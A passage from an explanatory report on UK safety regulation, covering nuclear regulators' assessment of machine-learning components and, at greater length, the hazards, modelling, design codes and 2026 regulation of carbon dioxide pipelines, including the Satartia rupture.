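Machine-learning software is harder to fit into this scheme because its developers do not write out the rules it follows. They give an algorithm many examples, and the algorithm adjusts a model until its answers match them. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), by the safety consultancy Adelard, assessed whether existing nuclear regulation was adequate for the technology. In 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency piloted a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use together before anyone has to make a formal decision. In 2024, ONR and the American and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles that classify uses of AI by how much autonomy the system has and how serious its failure would be.

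ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a second sandbox, which finished in March 2026. The regulators and four nuclear companies considered using machine learning to inspect X-ray images of welds and to characterise radioactive waste. In both applications, the model performs one task and stops learning before it goes into service.

For welds, the target is the industry standard of detecting 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence. By the formula, finding 29 defects out of 29 would be enough. But the test defects should resemble those in real welds, which are scarce because the welds are made well. ONR suggests considering data from other applications or artificial images, though either would weaken the assumption that the tests represent actual use. The developers were also training and testing their models only on images that contained defects, so the tests could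 not measure how often a model rejects a sound weld.

One of the waste projects would use a camera and a model to pick out items for separate storage. The model currently finds about 80% of them, whereas the existing manual process has sent nothing to the wrong place. A conventional radiation detector would check the items the model picks out, which should catch any picked by mistake. ONR's description is less clear about what would catch an item the model missed.

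ONR found no fundamental reason why these concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation, though it stressed that this was not a formal regulatory position. In some of the applications, the model played only a small part in the overall process, and other steps would partly compensate for its mistakes. ONR was more cautious about cases where failure would have significant consequences. Summarising research it had commissioned, it said nobody had yet identified suitable ways to assure safety and security in such cases, though it saw signs that careful system design might make an adequate case possible in some applications.

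Adelard gave the reasons for this caution in a 2026 report for ONR. Testers can check a conventional program against its specification. If anyone could specify the correct answer for every image of a weld, a programmer could probably write ordinary software to do the job. An AI component has its training examples as its specification, and these may not match what the designer intended. Mistakes are also hard to correct, because retraining the model can change its answer to any input, including inputs it used to get right. Adelard concluded that in many cases no amount of testing is likely to give as much confidence in an AI component as dutyholders expect of conventional software.

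Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) suggests that ONR consider replacing the two legs for AI with more detailed arguments about particular properties of the system. ONR has not adopted this proposal. The two legs are difficult to apply to AI because a supplier can follow an excellent process and still not know what its model has learned, and an independent team can't read the model's millions of numbers the way it reads source code.

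Adelard would start with systems whose mistakes can do little harm, then move to those that conventional equipment can keep within safe limits. For example, a model might decide when to shut down a process, with an ordinary protection system as backup in case the model fails to act. HSE sought much the same remedy for the EPR. It works best when a failure is obvious, but some of a model's errors look plausible, and Adelard warns that both a monitor and a human operator may miss them for some time.

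ONR suggests that an operator could also learn from early use, provided the system fails safely. The operator would begin with strict controls, such as a person checking every item of waste, and remove some of them as the record of correct decisions grew. To claim with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 1 item in 100, the operator would need 299 consecutive successes. If the operator then retrained the model on the waste it had sorted, those successes would no longer count directly towards the claim, and the operator would have to show how much of the evidence still applied.

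## Finding out how dangerous a carbon dioxide pipeline is

Engineers were unsure even how large an accident at a carbon dioxide pipeline could be. They had a good idea of what a reactor accident could do, although nobody could calculate how often the reactor's software would fail. Drinks makers and gas suppliers had handled carbon dioxide for decades, mostly chilled and at about 20 bar, and a site might hold 1,000 tonnes. Then companies proposed to capture it from power stations and pump it under the seabed. Harper's *Assessment of the major hazard potential of carbon dioxide (CO2)* (2011), a paper for HSE, estimated that a single pipeline could hold 10,000 tonnes and a large cluster of pipelines 100,000. Connolly and Cusco (2007) had already reported that HSE knew too little about how carbon dioxide behaves when it escapes from very high pressure.

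### What happens when the pipe breaks

Long pipelines usually carry carbon dioxide in its dense phase because a pipe holds far more of it that way. In *Managing the Major Accident Potential of Carbon Capture and Storage CO2* (2021), Holt and Simms, consultants at the engineering firm DNV, give the example of a pipe 100 km long and 90 cm wide. It would hold about 5,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide as a gas or about 60,000 tonnes as a liquid. At atmospheric pressure, those 60,000 tonnes would expand to about 30 million cubic metres.

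When the pipe breaks, the pressure falls and the liquid starts to boil, which cools it sharply. In Holt and Simms's example, carbon dioxide that starts at 100 bar and 10°C cools to −28°C as the pressure falls to 15 bar, and to −60°C at 4 bar. Carbon dioxide can't exist as a liquid below about 5 bar, so any remaining liquid freezes. At atmospheric pressure, what remains is a mixture of gas and dry ice at −78°C. If liquid escapes from a vessel at 15 bar and −28°C, about half of it turns solid.

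Most of the dry ice may travel with the jet and turn to gas as it mixes with air. Some can settle on the ground and give off gas slowly. Carbon dioxide is about 1.5 times as dense as air at the same temperature, and denser when it is cold, so the cloud stays low and flows downhill. According to HSE's *General hazards of Carbon Dioxide*, the gas can collect in trenches and hollows. The cold can also create fog, which makes it harder for people to find their way out, and pure carbon dioxide has no colour or smell to warn them.

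Natural gas, unlike carbon dioxide, is lighter than air, so it tends to rise when it leaks, and most of the danger comes from fire. Carbon dioxide doesn't burn, but a leak can still kill people.

### How much carbon dioxide is harmful

Carbon dioxide can suffocate people by displacing oxygen when it makes up about 50% of the air, according to Harper. It is poisonous at much lower concentrations because it makes the blood more acidic and affects breathing, the heart and the nervous system. At 15% it is an immediate threat to life.

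HSE measures exposure to a poisonous gas by its "toxic load". For many gases, this is the concentration multiplied by the time a person breathes it, so half the concentration for twice as long does the same harm. Other gases need a power, *n*:

toxic load = cⁿ × t

Here *c* is the concentration in parts per million and *t* is the time in minutes. For carbon dioxide, HSE's *Assessment of the Dangerous Toxic Load (DTL) for Specified Level of Toxicity* sets *n* at 8 and gives two thresholds. At a load of 1.5 × 10⁴⁰, the Specified Level of Toxicity (SLOT), almost everyone exposed is in severe distress and about 1% to 5% die. At 1.5 × 10⁴¹, the Significant Likelihood of Death (SLOD), half of those exposed die.

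Dividing 1.5 × 10⁴⁰ by the time in minutes and taking the eighth root gives the concentration that reaches the lower threshold. For one minute, it is about 105,000 parts per million, or 10.5% of the air. For 60 minutes, the division gives 2.5 × 10³⁸, whose eighth root is about 63,000 parts per million, or 6.3%.

| Time in the cloud | Concentration at which 1% to 5% die | Concentration at which half die |
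|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10.5% | 14.0% |
| 10 minutes | 7.9% | 10.5% |
| 30 minutes | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| 60 minutes | 6.3% | 8.4% |

Breathing the gas for sixty times as long lowers the dangerous concentration by only 40%, whereas doubling the concentration multiplies the toxic load by 256. Small errors in a predicted concentration can therefore greatly change the estimated number of deaths. If a computer model predicts a concentration that is a quarter too low, an analyst could expect a few deaths in a hundred in a place where half the people would die.

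The thresholds are based on little evidence. HSE normally derives them from animal tests, but animals can withstand carbon dioxide concentrations above 30%, according to an HSE policy adviser's presentation, *CCSA Heath and Safety Working Group Meeting* (Jeffrey, 2025). The Dutch public health institute RIVM (2022) found that the documented human evidence on acute poisoning consisted of one accidental death, a mention of mortality in a document on spacecraft air, and some cases of unconsciousness.

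In one of those cases, people passed out after 20 to 52 seconds at 17% carbon dioxide. By HSE's formula, even 20 seconds at that concentration gives about one and a half times the load expected to kill half of those exposed, but RIVM's table lists unconsciousness and no deaths. The formula may therefore be too cautious for very short exposures. That gives little reassurance about a real accident, because a person who passes out in a cloud of the gas keeps breathing it.

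Jeffrey reports that toxicologists may need separate formulas for high and low concentrations but lack the data to develop them, and that further tests on people or animals would add little. Neither Britain nor the Netherlands plans to change its thresholds. Norway and Belgium also use HSE's figures, so agreement between their risk assessments and Britain's does not independently support those figures.

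### The comparison with natural gas

HSE already regulated natural gas as a dangerous fluid in pipelines above 7 bar, and it wanted to know whether to regulate carbon dioxide the same way. An early study of hazard distances suggested that it should. HSE then commissioned a study of the risk, *Comparison of risks from carbon dioxide and natural gas pipelines*. Wilday, McGillivray and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparison of Hazard and Risks for Carbon Dioxide and Natural Gas*, used the dimensions of a real gas pipeline, 18 km long and 76 cm wide, and changed only the fluid.

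They modelled carbon dioxide only as a gas, at 32 bar or less, because the dispersion software of the time couldn't handle solid particles. For each fluid, they calculated how far the lower level of harm would reach after a rupture. They then combined the risks from ruptures and smaller leaks to find the distance at which a person's annual chance of that harm fell to 0.3 in a million, which marks the outer limit of the area where HSE advises on new buildings.

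| | Carbon dioxide | Natural gas |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of a rupture at 32 bar | 136 m | 306 m |
| Reach of a rupture at 7 bar, light wind | 126 m | 138 m |
| Assumed chance of a rupture per km per year, 32 bar | 1 in 29,500 | 1 in 365,000 |
| Distance to a risk of 0.3 in a million, 32 bar | 67 m | 100 m |
| Distance to a risk of 0.3 in a million, 15 bar | 55 m | Risk never that high |

A natural gas fireball spreads in every direction, while carbon dioxide forms a long plume downwind. Carbon dioxide posed the greater risk close to the 32-bar pipeline, but natural gas posed the greater risk beyond about 60 m. Wilday and colleagues judged the two risks broadly comparable.

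That judgement depends heavily on the third row of the table, where a carbon dioxide rupture is about twelve times as likely as a natural gas one. Hardly any of this difference came from experience with carbon dioxide pipelines. A review for HSE had found few relevant data and suggested, as a precaution, using the failure rates of hazardous-liquid pipelines. If carbon dioxide pipelines rupture as rarely as natural gas pipelines, the risk from ruptures is only about a twelfth of what the study calculated. The study also left out dense-phase carbon dioxide, the form that companies wanted to transport, and Wilday and colleagues expected it to produce larger distances.

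### Models that nobody could check

Harper's 2011 assessment examined whether a sudden release of carbon dioxide could cause a major accident. It dealt mainly with large storage vessels, including those holding cold liquid and those holding carbon dioxide at 100 bar. HSE's standard programs could not model this adequately. For a 60-tonne release, the program that converts concentrations into toxic loads gave no meaningful result. The modellers got a distance of up to 160 m only by assuming that all 60 tonnes was dry ice and turned to gas at once.

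HSE also used PHAST, a commercial program from DNV. DNV had improved it with measurements from experiments at Spadeadam, a test site in the north of England, but the measurements were confidential, so HSE could not judge how well the program fitted them. As a check, HSE fed PHAST's description of the early cloud into DRIFT, its preferred dispersion program. The resulting distances were between 1.3 and 3.9 times as long as those from PHAST alone. For 1,000 tonnes stored at 20 bar and −17°C, for example, the distance to the edge of the dangerous area rose from 85 m to 263 m, which makes a circle of that radius nearly ten times as large in area.

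Harper concluded that a large vessel could endanger people within 50 to 400 m, and that carbon dioxide could cause a major accident. The disagreement between the programs didn't change this conclusion, because even the shorter distances were enough to cause concern. The disagreement would matter much more to somebody deciding whether a pipeline may pass 200 m from a school.

### Testing the models against real releases

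Several research projects aimed to supply the missing measurements. National Grid funded one called COOLTRANS, and DNV led another, CO2PIPETRANS, with several companies. The CO2PIPETRANS team released cold liquid carbon dioxide at 150 bar through a half-inch opening in one test, and released carbon dioxide into an enclosed space in another. Harper expected the data to finally let developers validate their models. A few years later, many of the guidelines for these pipelines still listed the shortage of experiments as a problem.

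The European project CO2PipeHaz combined new experiments with new models. In *The CO2PipeHaz Good Practice Guidelines for CO2 pipeline safety*, Wilday, Saw and colleagues describe how the French institute INERIS released carbon dioxide from a two-cubic-metre vessel through a pipe 50 mm wide. Dalian University of Technology in China emptied a 40 m pipe of the same width and measured the pressure and temperature along it. Part of the pipe was transparent, so the researchers could watch the fluid inside.

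The project's modellers divided an accident into three stages and fed the output of each model into the next. The first model calculates how fast carbon dioxide leaves the pipe, the second covers the violent expansion near the break, and the third covers the drifting cloud. The new expansion model predicted far less dry ice than earlier methods and matched the experiments better. Two detailed programs for the drifting cloud also passed their comparison with the measurements, but Wilday and colleagues do not give the size of the errors. Without that figure, "successfully validated" is hard to interpret, because the toxic load depends on the eighth power of concentration and a small error in concentration becomes a much larger error in toxic load. The tests were also limited in scale, since a 24-inch pipeline has well over 100 times the cross-section of the pipes they used.

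Gant, Kelsey and colleagues (2012) varied PHAST's inputs to find out which ones affected the length of the plume. The size of the hole mattered most by far. The height of the release came next, because a jet close to the ground draws in less air and stays concentrated for longer. An analyst can use this method to find out which inputs need the most care, but not to find a mistake in the equations.

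A newer project, Skylark, deals with larger pipelines and the ground around them. In September 2025, according to Jeffrey, HSE had just invited outside modellers to test their programs against the project's experiments in three exercises. They would predict the cloud as it leaves the crater of a burst pipe, then its spread over simple terrain and finally over complex terrain. The modellers take part unpaid and must sign a confidentiality agreement to see a subset of the data. Even this limited access is an improvement on 2011, when HSE had to use a program without seeing the measurements behind it.

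### The rupture at Satartia

On the evening of 22 February 2020, a 24-inch carbon dioxide pipeline broke on a hillside about a mile from Satartia, a village of around 50 people in Mississippi. The operator, Denbury, had installed it in 2009 to supply oilfields, where carbon dioxide helps push out more oil. The US pipeline regulator, PHMSA, describes its investigation in its *Failure Investigation Report* (2022).

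Over two months, the surrounding region had received 19 to 35 cm more rain than usual. The soil, a fine silt that slumps when wet, slid down the slope and pulled on the pipe until a weld between two sections broke around its full circumference. Laboratory tests found no defect in the weld, but part of the fracture was brittle, which is unusual when a pipe is pulled apart. PHMSA thought it plausible that a small leak came first and chilled the steel until it snapped.

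The escaping carbon dioxide dug a crater about 12 m deep on one side and covered the area in ice. Denbury's control room staff noticed the pressure drop within a minute and shut the valves by remote control seven minutes later, but the pipe went on emptying for hours. Some of the cloud ran downhill to the east and some filled the crater, with little wind to disperse it. As more gas came out, it spilled over the crest of the hill and flowed down the other side into Satartia.

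Car engines faltered in the cloud. The people in one vehicle were overcome and had to be rescued, and a woman who lived near the break passed out when she went to look. Around 200 people left the area or were turned back, 45 sought hospital treatment, and nobody died. The first page of PHMSA's report lists injuries as "None", so anyone compiling accident statistics from such pages would miss the injuries.

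Denbury had commissioned a dispersion model in 2011 to find out how far a release might spread on either side of the pipeline. Satartia lay outside the predicted zone, so the company left the village out of its public awareness programme and held no drills with the local emergency services. When residents reported a green fog and a foul smell, the responders suspected chlorine. They ordered the evacuation using a plume forecast from the National Weather Service. Denbury hadn't called them, and they then contacted the company about 40 minutes after the rupture.

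The pipeline's other protections had similar weaknesses. Denbury told PHMSA that the ground moved somewhere along the line two or three times a year. Denbury's plans mentioned this hazard but gave no detail on how to assess or prevent it, and its aerial patrols had found nothing wrong at the site. PHMSA proposed a penalty of about $3.9 million and settled on nearly $2.9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *PHMSA Issues $2.9 Million Penalty for Carbon Pipeline Rupture* (2023).

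### What Britain can learn from it

The clearest lesson is that a band of equal width on both sides of a pipeline doesn't allow for a slope or valley that carries the gas towards a town. Harper's calculations for storage vessels gave slightly shorter hazard distances in calm weather than in a breeze, but at Satartia the lack of wind helped the cloud to hold together and follow the land. The accident does not prove that HSE's 400 m was wrong. That figure is the distance at which exposure to a release from a vessel could be fatal, and nobody knows what concentration reached the village because air monitoring began more than three hours after the rupture.

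Denbury also relied on one model for too many purposes. The boundary it predicted determined which stretches of pipe needed extra attention, which residents received information and where the company trained with firefighters. Emergency planning should still work when an estimate is wrong, but Denbury's depended on the same faulty estimate. British operators could avoid this by briefing emergency services well beyond the predicted danger zone, which costs very little.

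The landslide is partly relevant to British pipelines. Mississippi's soil is unusually prone to slumping, but British hillsides also slip after heavy rain, and an operator can survey them. The rotten-egg smell came from hydrogen sulphide in the natural underground deposit that supplied Denbury's carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide captured from a British factory could have different impurities and give people no such warning.

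### What HSE still does not know

HSE updated its guidance in April 2026, after new regulations brought carbon dioxide pipelines under its offshore safety regime. Its *Major hazard potential of carbon capture utilisation and storage* tells operators to keep working on gaps in release modelling, separation distances and design. *Knowledge gaps in the risk assessment of hydrogen and carbon dioxide pipelines* (Chaplin, Gant and colleagues, 2023) had described the main problems more precisely as how fast dense-phase carbon dioxide leaves a broken pipe, how terrain affects the cloud, and how often pipelines will fail.

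Terrain is difficult to include in a risk assessment because each stretch of pipeline needs its own calculation, repeated for different winds and hole sizes. The CO2PipeHaz researchers showed that it can be done with simplified models. They recommend a quick method for the whole route and detailed simulation for the most dangerous sections. This works only if the quick method identifies the right sections, and a method that assumes flat ground may miss a valley that needs detailed simulation. Dry ice on the ground adds to the problem because it gives off gas gently, and slow-moving gas follows the terrain more closely than a jet does. Nobody has a good model of how fast the dry ice turns to gas.

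Failure rates will take longer to establish. HSE and the operators have several decades of records for natural gas, but Chaplin and colleagues point out that neither Britain nor the rest of Europe has a carbon dioxide transmission network to learn from. Operators would need about 88,000 kilometre-years without a rupture, or 88 years on a 1,000 km network, to show with 95% confidence that ruptures are rarer than the 1 in 29,500 per kilometre per year in the earlier comparison.

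Part of the natural gas record should still apply. Accidental damage by excavators and other outside work is the main cause of failure in buried pipelines, and carrying carbon dioxide does not make a pipe more likely to be hit. However, escaping carbon dioxide chills the steel, so a dent or crack that would only leak in a natural gas pipeline might grow into a rupture. Chaplin and colleagues therefore list the pipe's response to outside damage as an open question.

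American experience is a poor substitute. The pipeline at Satartia had ruptured once before, in 2018, when Denbury filled it with cold carbon dioxide from two places at once and the steel between them shrank. Two ruptures in about eleven years on a 124 km pipeline is more than 40 times the rate that Wilday and colleagues assumed in 2009, but this pipeline attracts attention because it failed, so its record isn't representative. An earlier PHMSA investigation traced two other failures on a Denbury line, in 2010 and 2011, to flaws from the pipe mill. Those failures could have happened with any fluid.

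Until better data are available, the calculated benefit of preventing a rupture will vary about twelvefold depending on whether the calculation uses the precautionary rupture rate or the natural gas rate. That difference can determine whether an operator has to pay for a protective measure.

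## Designing a carbon dioxide pipeline under codes written for other fluids

Suppose a carbon dioxide pipeline passes a town for 5 km, and the operator could use thicker pipe there. The thicker pipe would cost an extra £2 million and prevent every rupture on that stretch for 40 years, and each rupture would kill 20 people. At the precautionary rupture rate that Wilday and colleagues used, 1 in 29,500 per kilometre per year, the thicker pipe would prevent about 0.14 deaths. At HSE's current value of a life, that is worth about £310,000. With a disproportion factor of ten, the operator would have to spend up to £3.1 million, so it must buy the thicker pipe. At the natural gas rupture rate of 1 in 365,000, it would have to spend only up to about £250,000, so it could refuse to buy the thicker pipe.

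In February 2008, before Britain had any carbon dioxide pipelines of this kind, HSE said in *Pipeline design codes and standards for use in UK CO2 Storage* that where the possible consequences are high, it gives more weight to sound engineering and operating practice than to arguments about the probability of failure. The operator therefore can't expect to refuse the thicker pipe just by quoting the lower failure rate. It would have to show, from the properties of the steel and the loads on it, that the thinner pipe would withstand a blow from an excavator and stop a crack from spreading.

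HSE does not forbid probabilities. But in *Guidance on conveying carbon dioxide in pipelines in connection with carbon capture*, it wants operators to use sound engineering and empirical evidence to support any model that has not been fully validated, until detailed standards exist.

If the natural gas rate is correct, this policy costs about £180 million in thicker pipe per death prevented, and the operator could complain of over-design, as reactor builders do. However, ordering thicker pipe at the start costs far less than installing it after thinner pipe has been laid, and finding out which rate was correct could take decades of operation.

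### What the existing codes cover

In its 2008 note, HSE reviewed four general pipeline codes that designers could use in Britain. All four apply to carbon dioxide, and three class it as a non-flammable, non-toxic fluid that is a gas at ordinary temperature and pressure. None deals with dense-phase carbon dioxide. HSE considered the omission understandable because the industry had not yet needed such rules.

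HSE warned that a designer who follows a code may still fall short of the law if the hazard is high and the pipeline is not fully within the code's scope. The designer then has to work out which rules depend on the fluid. Rules for inspecting welds probably apply to carbon dioxide unchanged, but rules for steel toughness may not.

The "non-toxic" label is also a problem, because a fluid's class determines how cautious the codes require a design to be near people. HSE later advised designers to consider the same class as for high-pressure natural gas, citing research that it said had found similar risks from dense-phase carbon dioxide and natural gas. The advice is sensibly cautious, but the calculations that Wilday and colleagues published left out the dense phase, so the evidence for it is extrapolated from another form of carbon dioxide.

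The United States has long experience with carbon dioxide pipelines, but when HSE looked at American codes in 2008, it concluded that adopting them might bring limited technical benefit. The federal rules covered carbon dioxide only in its supercritical state, which is the dense phase above 31°C. One of the two main engineering standards excluded carbon dioxide, and the other did not list it among its intended fluids.

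### A crack that keeps running

Applying codes written for other fluids to carbon dioxide fails most clearly for cracks that run along a pipe. In a brittle fracture, cold steel snaps with little stretching. Designers prevent this by choosing steel that stays tough at the temperatures a leak could produce. In a ductile fracture, the steel stretches and tears. Escaping fluid pushes the torn edges apart behind the tip of the crack, which drives the crack forward, often at more than 100 metres per second.

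Meanwhile, a wave of falling pressure travels along the pipe away from the break. If the wave moves faster than the crack, the pressure at the crack tip falls until it can no longer tear the steel, and the crack stops. Otherwise, the crack can open hundreds of metres of pipe.

In natural gas, the pressure falls fairly smoothly. In dense-phase carbon dioxide, it drops almost at once to the saturation pressure, where the liquid starts to boil, and stays there for a while because the boiling liquid keeps producing gas. Pressure changes also travel slowly through a mixture of liquid and bubbles, so the crack can stay ahead of any further drop.

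Pure carbon dioxide boils at about 45 bar at 10°C and about 57 bar at 20°C, and small amounts of nitrogen or hydrogen raise this pressure. Running the pipeline at a somewhat lower pressure does not help if the fluid remains dense, because the fluid then cools less as it expands and boils at a slightly higher pressure.

Designers of natural gas pipelines usually check whether a pipe would stop a running crack with the "two-curve method", which the Battelle Memorial Institute developed in the 1970s. One curve shows how fast a crack runs at each pressure, and the other shows how fast each level of pressure travels along the pipe. For dense-phase carbon dioxide, the comparison reduces to whether the pipe can stop a crack while the fluid is at its saturation pressure.

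In Battelle's equation, even extremely tough steel stops a crack only if the stress around the pipe is below about 30% of the steel's "flow stress", which is slightly higher than the stress at which it begins to stretch permanently. The highest pressure at which a crack can stop is therefore

p = 2 × 0.3 × σ × t / D

where σ is the flow stress, *t* is the wall thickness and *D* is the pipe's diameter. The table applies this to a 24-inch (610 mm) pipe made of a common pipeline steel with a flow stress of about 5,200 bar. It compares a fairly pure fluid that boils at 55 bar with a less pure one that boils at 80 bar.

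| Wall thickness | Highest pressure at which a crack can stop | Fluid that boils at 55 bar | Fluid that boils at 80 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 mm | 49 bar | Crack runs | Crack runs |
| 12.7 mm | 65 bar | Crack can stop | Crack runs |
| 19.1 mm | 98 bar | Crack can stop | Crack can stop |

A wall can be strong enough for normal service and still fail this check. The 12.7 mm wall could hold about 135 bar under a common rule that limits the stress to 72% of the steel's yield strength, but it could not stop a crack if the pipe carried the less pure fluid, however tough the steel.

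Even these results are too optimistic. Battelle had fitted its two-curve method to burst tests with natural gas, in which the pressure does not stay constant for as long as it does with carbon dioxide. In the COOLTRANS programme, National Grid started cracks in full-size pipe filled with dense-phase carbon dioxide, including pipe 91 cm wide with walls 25 mm thick. These and later tests showed that a crack could run through pipe that the method predicted would stop it.

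As a result, designers no longer rely on the natural gas calculation alone. They leave a margin between the saturation pressure and the pressure at which the pipe should stop a crack, which can mean thicker walls or stricter limits on impurities. They can also fit crack arrestors, which are reinforcing bands or short lengths of stronger pipe placed at intervals. If the pipe or the fluid is unlike anything in earlier tests, they can burst a sample of the pipe filled with the intended mixture.

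Fracture control is a good example of what HSE means by putting engineering first. A designer can choose a pipe wall that stops cracks without knowing how often they will start. The burst tests still leave some uncertainty, but engineers can learn much more from a few tests about whether a crack stops than about an event that happens once in thousands of years.

### Water and impurities

Carbon dioxide and water form carbonic acid, which corrodes ordinary carbon steel. The operator therefore has to control the water content and choose materials that suit it. Other impurities can form acids with water, and HSE warns that some may be more dangerous than carbonic acid. Impurities can also damage the rubber-like seals in valves.

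Natural gas operators know how to dry a gas, but a carbon dioxide network may have many suppliers, each with its own mixture of impurities. HSE wants the operator to design each section of pipe for the mixture it will carry. If a fertiliser plant and a cement works share a pipeline, a breakdown at one could change the mixture downstream, which would affect both corrosion and the saturation pressure. The pressure also changes when factories start and stop, and repeated changes can slowly enlarge a small crack.

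### What the newer guidance supplies

DNV published a recommended practice for carbon dioxide pipelines, RP-J202, in 2010. The Energy Institute, a professional body, produced one guide to plant design and another to hazard analysis. HSE lists all three as relevant standards that supplement the general codes.

DNV has since replaced RP-J202 with RP-F104, which uses results from full-scale burst tests in its check for running cracks. Later designers therefore do not have to work out why the natural gas method fails. But the check is based on a limited number of tests, so it is most reliable for pipes and mixtures similar to those tested, and a designer who goes beyond them still needs new evidence.

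In April 2026, 18 years after its first note, HSE still described the dedicated design standards as developing. It warned that natural gas standards "may not always be sufficient" and required operators to show through engineering justification that they had controlled every major hazard of high-pressure carbon dioxide. Good practice for these pipelines is therefore only partly established.

### A dangerous fluid that the law did not list

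*The Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996* impose general duties on all pipeline operators and extra duties on operators of major accident hazard pipelines, which are those carrying a "dangerous fluid". These operators must notify HSE before building a pipeline and again before using it, write a major accident prevention document and prepare emergency procedures. The local authority must draw up an emergency plan. The list of dangerous fluids included natural gas above 7 bar but not carbon dioxide.

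In *Consultation on Amendments to the Pipeline Safety Regulations 1996*, which invited comments until March 2010, HSE proposed to add carbon dioxide to the fluids listed in the regulations, with no minimum pressure. It had calculated that a pipeline carrying carbon dioxide at 16 or 33 bar posed a risk comparable to the same pipeline carrying natural gas at 8 bar. (These pressures are absolute, and 8 bar absolute is about 7 bar gauge.) The risk from carbon dioxide at 8 bar was only slightly lower than at 16, so HSE saw little technical justification for any minimum. It admitted that its models were limited and that it had studied only one size of pipeline, and called the proposal precautionary.

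HSE wanted the change in force by October 2010, but carbon dioxide stayed off the list. In later guidance, HSE said it would consider changing the law if the evidence justified it. This was less cautious than its position in the consultation, where it had been willing to act before the uncertainty was resolved.

Developers still had a general duty to reduce risks to ALARP. HSE also required entrants in a 2007 government competition for a carbon capture power plant to make their safety demonstration as if carbon dioxide were already a dangerous substance. This requirement worked for companies that wanted public money, but it did not bind other developers or give local authorities any duties.

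HSE returned to the problem in *Proposed changes to the Major Hazards Regulatory Framework* (2024), after its lawyers advised that it was unclear whether carbon dioxide met the definition of a dangerous fluid. Without a change, HSE would not learn of a new carbon dioxide pipeline before construction, and no local authority would have to plan for a rupture.

HSE estimated that complying with the rules would cost between £5,400 and £260,000 a year for each onshore pipeline, with a best estimate of £83,000. A major accident could cost about £1 billion, but HSE did not know how much the rules would reduce the chance of one. At the best estimate, the rules would pay for themselves if they cut that chance by 1 in 12,000 a year on each pipeline. For a 100 km pipeline, this means preventing about 2% of ruptures if they occur at the precautionary rate, or 30% if they occur at the natural gas rate,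 assuming every rupture costs £1 billion. Most would probably cost less, so the rules would have to prevent a larger share.

The formal consultation ran from June to August 2025. HSE (2026) received 77 responses, though many respondents skipped questions. Forty supported classifying carbon dioxide as a dangerous fluid, and fewer than ten opposed it. Nine objected to requiring emergency shutdown valves on all offshore pipelines at least 40 mm wide, and wanted the requirement to depend on risk instead.

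Some respondents also thought HSE's cost estimates were too low. HSE had estimated £28,000 for an accident prevention document, but four respondents suggested figures from £40,000 to £200,000. HSE raised its estimate by 25%, to £35,000, which is still below the lowest of these. It had based its figures on oil and gas pipelines because no carbon dioxide pipelines were operating in Britain.

### What changed in April 2026

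Since 6 April 2026, any pipeline that carries carbon dioxide for capture and storage has counted as a major accident hazard pipeline, as HSE explains in *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production*. The new entry in the 1996 Regulations covers carbon dioxide "in any fluid state". Offshore storage installations now also need safety cases.

The change brought in controls on new buildings near onshore pipelines. Previously, a council could have approved a school beside a carbon dioxide pipeline without considering the pipeline. Now, when an operator notifies HSE of a pipeline, HSE sets a consultation distance on either side of it. UKOPA, the pipeline operators' association, states in *LA Planners Information Regarding Pipelines and Installations* (2025) that a local authority must use HSE's online planning tool before deciding on a planning application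 within that distance. UKOPA adds that planners should still consult the pipeline's operator even if HSE does not advise against the development.

These controls apply only to new development, so they don't protect people who already live along the route. HSE bases its planning advice on risk, as Tackling (2024) confirms in *Land use and emergency planning*. It can tell a designer to rely on engineering rather than a disputed rupture rate, but it needs a rate itself to calculate how far the planning zones should extend. For carbon dioxide, it also needs a model of where a released cloud would go.

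HSE described notification, normally made at least six months before construction, as a trigger for inspection and a chance to talk to the operator early. It is not an application for approval, so the operator of an onshore pipeline does not face a hold point like the one before reactor construction.

Carbon dioxide is still not classed as a dangerous substance under the separate regulations for sites that store hazardous materials. A capture plant comes under those regulations only if it holds enough of some other dangerous substance. Otherwise, only general health and safety law applies.

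This gap could matter most in ports. Dbouk, Teagle and colleagues point out in *Critical review and recommendations for strengthening health and safety* that regions without a pipeline to offshore storage may liquefy their carbon dioxide and ship it, which means storing it temporarily near the quay. They cite a 2008 accident in Mönchengladbach, Germany, in which a fire-extinguishing system released just 15 tonnes of the gas and poisoned 107 people. They recommend bringing carbon dioxide and its temporary storage under the site regulations.

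### HyNet's new and reused pipes

HyNet is a project to capture carbon dioxide from industry in north-west England and Wales and store it under Liverpool Bay. Its planning consent covers new pipelines and converted gas pipelines, as Holder reports in *'Major milestone': Liverpool Bay CO2 storage pipeline wins planning consent*.

HyNet's onshore design carries the carbon dioxide as a gas, which avoids the worst of the fracture problem. If a 24-inch pipe with a 9.5 mm wall carried the gas at 35 bar, for example, the pressure would be below the 49 bar at which very tough steel can stop a crack. The East Coast Cluster on Teesside also collects carbon dioxide as a gas on land, then compresses it to the dense phase before sending it offshore. Using gas on land follows HSE's preference for removing a hazard over controlling it, and keeps the pipeline closer to the experience with natural gas on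 which the codes are based. The drawbacks are that the pipe holds much less carbon dioxide and that a rupture could still poison people nearby.

An operator reusing a pipeline for carbon dioxide may have decades of inspection records, but the original designers chose the steel and seals for natural gas. HSE requires the operator to reassess the original design before changing the fluid. The operator has to establish how tough the old steel and welds are, whether the valve seals can tolerate the impurities in the carbon dioxide, and whether existing dents or corrosion matter more when a leak could chill the metal.

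Planning consent does not settle these questions. *The HyNet Carbon Dioxide Pipeline Order 2024* allows the developer to use the existing pipeline for carbon dioxide, but does not relieve the developer of any obligation under the 1996 Regulations. When ministers made the order, it was unclear whether those obligations included the extra duties for dangerous fluids. Those duties have applied since April 2026, so the operator must now have an accident prevention document and emergency procedures for a pipeline whose route already has consent.

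## Comparing hydrogen in homes with natural gas

Converting a gas network to hydrogen also puts a new fluid into old pipes, but these pipes run into people's homes. Engineers studying the conversion have one advantage over the designers of carbon dioxide pipelines, because natural gas already does the same job in the same houses and there is a record of its accidents.

Analysts can compare the two gases by following an accident step by step. For someone to be injured, gas has to leak, build up in a room and ignite, and the explosion has to be strong enough to hurt them. At each step, analysts start from experience with natural gas and estimate what hydrogen would change. To estimate the number of injuries per year, they multiply the expected number of explosions of each size by the average number of people an explosion of that size would injure, then add up the results.

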